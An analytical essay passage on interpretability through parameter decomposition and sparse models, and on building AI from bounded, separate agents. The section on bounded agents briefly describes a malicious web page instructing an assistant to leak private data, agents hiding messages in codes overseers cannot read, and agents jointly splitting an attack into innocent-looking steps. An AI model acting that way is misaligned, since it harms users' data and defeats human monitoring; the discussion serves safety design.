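If features are directions and not neurons, researchers have to choose which directions to measure along, and the choice can make coupling appear or vanish. Take a layer that turns two numbers, a and b, into a + 0.9b and 0.9a + b. Its matrix is

[[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

and each output depends almost equally on both inputs. Now describe the same layer by the sum and the difference of the two numbers. The layer multiplies the sum by 1.9 and the difference by 0.1, and neither affects the other. The strongly coupled matrix has become a diagonal one, with 1.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal.

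Every symmetric matrix, even one filled with random numbers, has coordinates that evolve independently, so finding such coordinates is no evidence of real parts. The patterns of temperature difference in the four-cubicle building are coordinates of this kind, and they evolve independently even if the wall between the rooms is as thin as the partitions. The evidence for rooms was the gap between the slow and fast rates, and the match between the slow pattern and the position of the wall. Most weight matrices are not symmetric, but a related technique, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into independent channels, each with its own input and output direction.

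The nonlinear step between layers restricts this freedom. A common version sets each neuron's value to zero if it is negative. If two neurons hold 3 and −1, their sum is 2 and their difference is 4. The step changes the values to 3 and 0, so the sum becomes 3. If they hold 1 and 1, their sum is also 2 but their difference is 0, and the step changes neither. The step's effect on the sum depends on the difference, so the two coordinates that were independent in the matrix are coupled again. A convincing decomposition therefore has to hold across the nonlinear steps and on many inputs, and it should predict what happens when somebody removes a part.

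### Splitting up the parameters

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for parts in the weights. They write all of a network's parameters as one long vector and try to express it as a sum of vectors they call parameter components. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. One component should then contain only the machinery for that fact. Deleting that component should do no harm on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

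Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, adjusts the components to meet three criteria. The components should be faithful, so the method penalises any difference between their sum and the original parameters. They should be minimal, meaning the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input. The method therefore estimates how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top contributors, and adjusts those to bring the output closer to the original network's. The components should also be simple, so the method penalises the ones in use for spreading over more layers or independent channels than necessary.

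The criteria are only useful together. A list of all the neurons is faithful but needlessly long, while the whole network taken as a single component is faithful and minimal but explains nothing. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. One had features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the last spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with a small error.

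The earlier method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to use on much larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* with a method that handled slightly larger models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the new method uses subcomponents that each contain a single channel, and that it learns to predict which of them matter for a given input instead of keeping a fixed number.

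In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, apart from the matrices that convert words to numbers and back. They also made the test of whether a subcomponent matters stricter. Two subcomponents that push the output in opposite directions can look unimportant if researchers only remove them together. The new method therefore requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents is partly or wholly removed, and during training it searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

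The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and on average 205 of them matter at any one position in the text. Many have a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the model's attention to recent words back to a pair of subcomponents spread over several heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, that attention disappeared from every head that had shown it. They also edited one subcomponent by hand, which changed the emoticons the model predicts.

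However, the short description loses a good deal of accuracy. The last column of the table gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Parameters in use | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
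| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts that the method labels unimportant also matter in combination. A 20-step search for the most damaging removal made the model's predictions diverge from the original by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical, and a 320-step search made them diverge by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues would like a more robust decomposition but don't expect complete robustness, because the inactive parts are slightly involved in the computation. Their slight involvement is much like Simon's weak links, which one can ignore for many purposes but not all.

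They describe their model as still small. In larger models, researchers have mostly decomposed the network's activity, not its parameters. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which a dictionary of 16 million features replaced a single layer. The altered model performed only as well as the original had after 10 per cent of its training. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits, or small networks of interacting features, in production language models. Their method needs a separate analysis for each prompt to get clean circuits, and it does not fully explain which tokens attention heads attend to.

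### Training networks to come apart

Researchers can train a network to have parts instead of searching for them afterwards. Filan and colleagues asked in 2021 how far ordinary networks divide into clusters of neurons without such training, and later work asked whether the neurons in these clusters belong together more than random sets do. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, encouraged clusters to form by penalising long connections, much as the evolution experiments penalised connections. Their small networks learned by trial and error to move around a grid. As the penalty grew, the networks separated into modules that each handled movement along one axis.

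Soligo and colleagues checked what a module did by setting all its parameters to a large negative number, which effectively disables the module. This reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent in one network, and forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in another. When modules appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent in two tasks that involved avoiding moving obstacles, and by 0.8 per cent in a task that involved reaching the right key.

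The networks that lost the least performance did not have the most separate modules, though. In a key-task network trained with roughly the penalty that lowered performance by 0.8 per cent, disabling one module cut up-and-down moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other cut left-and-right moves by only 42 per cent. The 95 per cent result came from a penalty six times as strong. Even then, both modules in the key task used the information about which key to reach, because both needed it. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the same training produced a single module for the video game Pong, where movement is simpler.

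In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied a related idea to language models. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze the rest of the model at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

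The circuit for closing strings has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then carries the type of mark forward to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Another circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested, is much less isolated. Its six main channels have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

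The researchers used their understanding of the counting circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right, and that sparse models can reveal how ordinary ones work.

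The drawback is far greater than in the grid tasks. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and interpretability, but they are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The group also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

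*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual meanings that people can identify. In ordinary models, superposition generally prevents this. But according to the paper, one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so its role in one task may not show what it does in others.

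### The dispute over decomposition

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave because the field rests on a flawed assumption. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind researchers had announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more hopeful, writing that the field might achieve an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that their model would make mistakes on long lists, which shows that the methods give some insight. However, this evidence comes from small models and tasks they chose for their simplicity.

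Schierwagen makes a more general case against decomposing brains. When a system's parts interact strongly and nonlinearly, the state of almost any part affects almost every other, so studying the parts separately does not work. Schierwagen quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who says that when parts have evolved together, even identifying the relevant ones may be hard. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so a network fits Levins's description better than it fits the watchmaker parable. It may never have had stable subassemblies that worked on their own. Schierwagen also objects that functions need not correspond to physical structures. This is a reason not to treat neurons or heads as the parts, but parameter decomposition allows for this mismatch because a component can spread across the whole network.

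In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and Williams and colleagues see no reason why networks should have a single correct decomposition either. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. Sparse autoencoders split features more finely as their dictionaries grow, but on this view that need not be a problem. Their reply addresses the charge of reductionism but does not show that any decomposition of a large model will be good enough for these purposes.

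Bushnaq and colleagues have some evidence that the number of parts isn't arbitrary. They gave their method between half and four times its usual supply of subcomponents, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. By contrast, two methods that decompose activity used more features whenever more were available. The result suggests that the network limits the number of parts, at least for one definition of a part. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one, and another could divide the same network differently.

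Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a limit on an explanation's error and then choosing the shortest explanation within that limit. The limit depends on what the interpreter wants to know, just as Simon let the investigator decide which forces count as weak. Simon also tied understanding to short descriptions. He used repeated patterns to describe an array of 64 letters with 35 symbols, but pointed out that a structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Researchers could still read every parameter of such a model, but they could not describe it more simply.

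## Should AI systems be built from separate parts?

Engineers can build an AI system from parts that people already understand, instead of taking a finished network apart. The parts are usually agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions. A program or another agent passes work between them. One group of researchers took its design rules directly from Simon, and others reached similar designs independently.

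### Simon's principles as design rules

*Beyond Black Boxes*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, describes Aristotle, a system of agents that helps managers develop business strategies. Its designers turned three of Simon's ideas into rules. The first is hierarchy, so a coordinator directs specialised agents, which in turn use tools and data sources. The second is near-decomposability, so each agent does most of its work internally and exchanges only messages and shared documents with the others. The third is the use of stable intermediate forms, which are the shared documents. Agents finish each document, such as a problem statement or a diagram of causes and effects, so a manager can interrupt the work, revise one document and keep the rest.

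The full system has ten agents, but in December 2024 the designers tested a version with three. One agent routed each request, another generated theories about how a business could create value, and the third explained and coached. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 976 managers in the experiment watched a short video about the method and wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager then revised the plan alone, with ordinary GPT-4o, or with the three agents. Two experts rated every plan before and after revision, without knowing which help each manager had received.

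The table gives the average change compared with managers who had no AI. Asterisks mark differences that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if the help had no effect.

| Managers | Measure | GPT-4o | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | Quality, rated by experts (1 to 5) | +0.26* | −0.03 |
| All 976 | Own estimate of the chance of success (percentage points) | +1.7 | +3.3* |
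| 184 with at least ten years in management | Quality, rated by experts | +0.20 | +0.42* |
| 184 with at least ten years in management | Own confidence in the plan (1 to 7) | +0.23 | +0.39* |
| 113 with PhDs | Quality, rated by experts | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| 113 with PhDs | Own estimate of the chance of success (percentage points) | +4.7* | +8.4* |

On average, the agents made managers more optimistic without improving their plans, while ordinary GPT-4o did improve the plans. Experienced managers did better with the agents. Their confidence also rose, though the abstract describes their gain as coming "without confidence inflation". Better plans may have justified the rise. The result for this group is also fragile, because it only just passes the 5 per cent significance threshold, it is one of many comparisons, and the gap between the agents and GPT-4o (0.22) is about the size of the standard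 error on either figure.

The experiment is a weak test of Simon's principles. The agents had instructions about the strategy method that ordinary GPT-4o lacked, so the experiment can't show how much of any difference came from dividing the work. Managers who used AI sent about two messages on average, so the router had few messages to direct. The designers also chose an easy problem and a stripped-down system to make a benefit hard to find, so the disappointing average is little evidence of how the ten-agent version would perform.

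### A million steps without an error

Dividing the work had a much clearer benefit in an experiment with far smaller parts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier that year, other researchers had found that leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

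Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move. The agent receives a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. The next agent receives that move and position but no earlier moves, so a long history cannot interfere with its choice.

This division does not make the system reliable by itself. If each agent is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is still practically zero. The system therefore asks for several independent answers at each step and continues until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose that each answer is correct with probability p, and that all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. The correct answer then wins with probability

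1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of completing s steps without an error is this number raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Error rate 1 in 10 | Error rate 1 in 100 | Error rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

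At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about a thousand times as long at the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the model got some steps wrong repeatedly. To reduce these repeated errors, the system discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding answers barely changed the overall error rate, since few were that long, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong.

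The system made every move correctly using a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and a required lead of three votes. Most steps needed only the first three votes, though one took 18 rounds.

Meyerson and colleagues do not use the watchmaker parable, but the two cases have a similar structure. Their system is less like Hora than like a Tempus who loses only the part in his hand when the phone rings, because it saves its position after every move and builds no larger subassemblies. Its success is therefore evidence for saving progress often, but not for hierarchy. In both cases, the expected work grows exponentially with the number of steps between saves. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, at an error rate of 1 in 100 and a target of 95 per cent reliability, giving each agent 100 moves would roughly double the cost of solving the puzzle. Giving each agent 1,000 moves would multiply the cost by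 about 17,000, because two answers count as the same vote only if every move in them matches.

Unlike the agents, the watchmakers always know when something has gone wrong, because a phone call makes the unfinished watch fall apart. An agent that receives a wrong position gets no sign that it is wrong. Saving progress limits the work that an error destroys only if somebody detects the error before the system saves it and builds on it.

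The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. Its rules divide the task into moves, the strategy in the prompt determines each move, and the position of the disks is all the next agent needs to know. Since the correct moves are known, Meyerson and colleagues could measure the model's error rate on a sample and choose the required lead in advance. They acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle, but they were testing whether agents can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had some agents propose ways to split the problem and others vote on the proposals, with results they call promising.

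### Errors that voting cannot remove

People have to guess where to divide most problems. Egidi and Marengo, in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, argue that this is because whole problems are too large for people to calculate. Treating the pieces as independent almost inevitably ignores some links between them, which leads to systematic mistakes. They think better coordination cannot fully fix this, because the loss comes from separating things that depend on each other.

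Egidi and Marengo admire Simon's theory and accept that weak links help a system contain damage and adapt. But they also report Simon's observation that joining stable parts tends to produce a nearly decomposable system, whereas economic organisations more often become nearly decomposable by dividing something that used to be whole. Teams of agents usually arise in the second way, when a designer divides up a task. The watchmaker parable describes joining stable parts, so it gives no reason to expect the pieces of that task to be weakly coupled.

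Suppose one agent books a flight and another arranges the journey from the airport. The cheapest flight costs £100 but lands at midnight, when the only way into town is a £60 taxi. A £130 flight lands at noon, when a bus costs £10. The first agent chooses the £100 flight, the second books the taxi, and the trip costs £160 when it could have cost £140. Both agents have solved their problems correctly. Voting would not help, because a hundred copies of the first agent would all choose the same flight. Voting removes random errors within a part, but the error here is in how the problem was divided, which is the kind Egidi and Marengo are concerned with.

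If they are right, teams of agents should do well when the pieces of a task are nearly independent and badly when they are not. Recent comparisons broadly fit this prediction. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) summarises two studies from the same year. Several agents look more attractive for parallel work, exploration, and tasks with distinct roles, while a single agent may be better when the task requires sequential reasoning or a single shared context. One of the studies, by Tran and Kiela, found that single agents did better on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning when both sides had the same budget of thinking tokens. Equal budgets matter because a team can otherwise win simply by doing more computation.

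The Towers of Hanoi is a completely sequential task, though, and dividing it worked, so sequence alone is not the problem. A chain of agents can work if each one passes on everything that later agents will need. In the Towers of Hanoi, an agent only has to pass on the position of the disks, which takes a few dozen numbers. A half-finished argument or computer program is much harder to hand over, because a later step may depend on a reason that nobody wrote down.

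### Limited agents as a safety measure

Hyland and colleagues want to divide AI systems mainly for safety, and would accept less general ability for the same computing power in return. They propose systems of *bounded* agents, each deliberately limited in what it can observe, remember, compute or do. Each agent has defined inputs, outputs and permissions, and leaves records that people can inspect. For example, a company's assistant should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted web pages and the freedom to send messages outside the company. With all three, a malicious web page could instruct the assistant to send the private data to a stranger. If separate agents hold these permissions, the attack has to pass through a channel that somebody can monitor.

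Hyland and colleagues argue that inspectors could test each agent against a narrow specification, trace a failure to one part and repair it without disturbing the rest. Agents could also check one another's work, and a narrow agent should be less able to scheme. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, and they do not claim that such systems are always preferable. They cite *The Architecture of Complexity* only once, for the point that a whole can behave in ways that differ qualitatively from its parts, which is an objection to their proposal.

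Hyland and colleagues reply that people can read messages between agents more easily than the internal activity of a large model, so a system of agents may be "less mechanistically transparent but more governable". This depends on the messages meaning what they appear to mean, and the paper lists as an open problem how to prevent agents from using codes that people cannot read. Limiting the number or length of messages also doesn't necessarily make the coupling weak. The word "approved" is a very short message, but it can make another agent transfer money or delete a database, much as a slight rise in temperature switched on the cooling unit in room B.

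Dangerous abilities can also arise from combinations of harmless ones. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that agents may together break into systems that none could enter alone, or split an attack into steps that each look innocent. Testing agents one at a time would miss this. Having several agents check the same work protects well only if they fail independently, and agents that share training data or tools may share blind spots. Meyerson and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when some moves repeatedly confused the same model.

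Some tasks, such as open-ended research, may need one agent with broad abilities. Hyland and colleagues would allow such agents where necessary and give them wide access only by deliberate choice. That is reasonable, but the proposal then offers the least protection on the tasks for which people most want powerful AI.

The coordinator presents a similar difficulty. There is a strong practical reason to have one, since ten agents need only ten links if they communicate through a coordinator, compared with 45 if every agent talks to every other. But a coordinator that sees all the information and commands all the agents is a single powerful system again. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates, having several check one another, and referring safety-critical decisions to people. A coordinator can be very limited, like the router in the small version of Aristotle, which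 only sorted requests into two kinds. But a system that has to divide up an unfamiliar problem needs a coordinator that understands much more.

Agents may also fail to correct one another in the way proposed. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that agents in a group can agree too readily or lose their distinct roles, and that one agent's misaligned output can mislead the agents that read it and set off further failures. These failures arise in the links between agents, which Egidi and Marengo expect a division to neglect. Hyland and colleagues therefore want tests and safeguards for the whole system as well as for each agent. But inspecting the whole system is less convenient than only checking each agent against a narrow specification.

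### One general model or many specialised parts

Hyland and colleagues concede that scaling, or training ever larger models on more data with more computing power, has been "the defining success story of modern AI". *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews the dispute between scaling and modular design, and cites Simon on why natural systems are modular. Supporters of scaling cite measurements showing that performance improves consistently as models and datasets grow. They also cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that progress comes from scale and not from handcrafted design. Sutton's view resembles Egidi and Marengo's argument, since a designer who chooses the parts in advance also locks in any mistakes about where the divisions should be.

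The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem, and Salatiello infers from it that engineers should build specialised modules. The inference is weak because the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, which one general model can exploit. Salatiello also points to the cost of scaling, its environmental impact and the limited supply of training data. These are reasons to want an alternative, but they don't show that modular systems would perform better.

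Experiments on modular networks are more informative. Salatiello reports that these networks can become very good at combining familiar rules in new ways, but only when researchers know the task's structure and use it to assign modules to subtasks. When the structure is unknown, as it usually is in practice, the modules often fail to specialise and the networks show no consistent advantage.

The Towers of Hanoi result has the same limitation, although it shows how large the benefit can be when the structure is known. Without voting, a model would need an error rate of about one in 20 million to have a 95 per cent chance of completing all the moves. With a required lead of three votes, an error rate of one in a thousand is more than enough. Meyerson and colleagues also found that small models made about as few errors on single moves as more advanced reasoning models, so a more capable model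 would have helped little. But a more capable model may be the only option for a task that nobody knows how to divide.

Designers can also combine modularity with scale. In a *mixture of experts*, a large model contains many subnetworks, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. Salatiello cites a 2017 design that increased a model's capacity a thousandfold with only a modest rise in computation, and a later one that sent each token to a single expert and trained seven times faster. The designers did not have to know how to divide the task, because training determined what each expert did. But the experts may not have roles that a person would recognise, so the model can be efficient without providing the separate, inspectable parts that Hyland and colleagues want.
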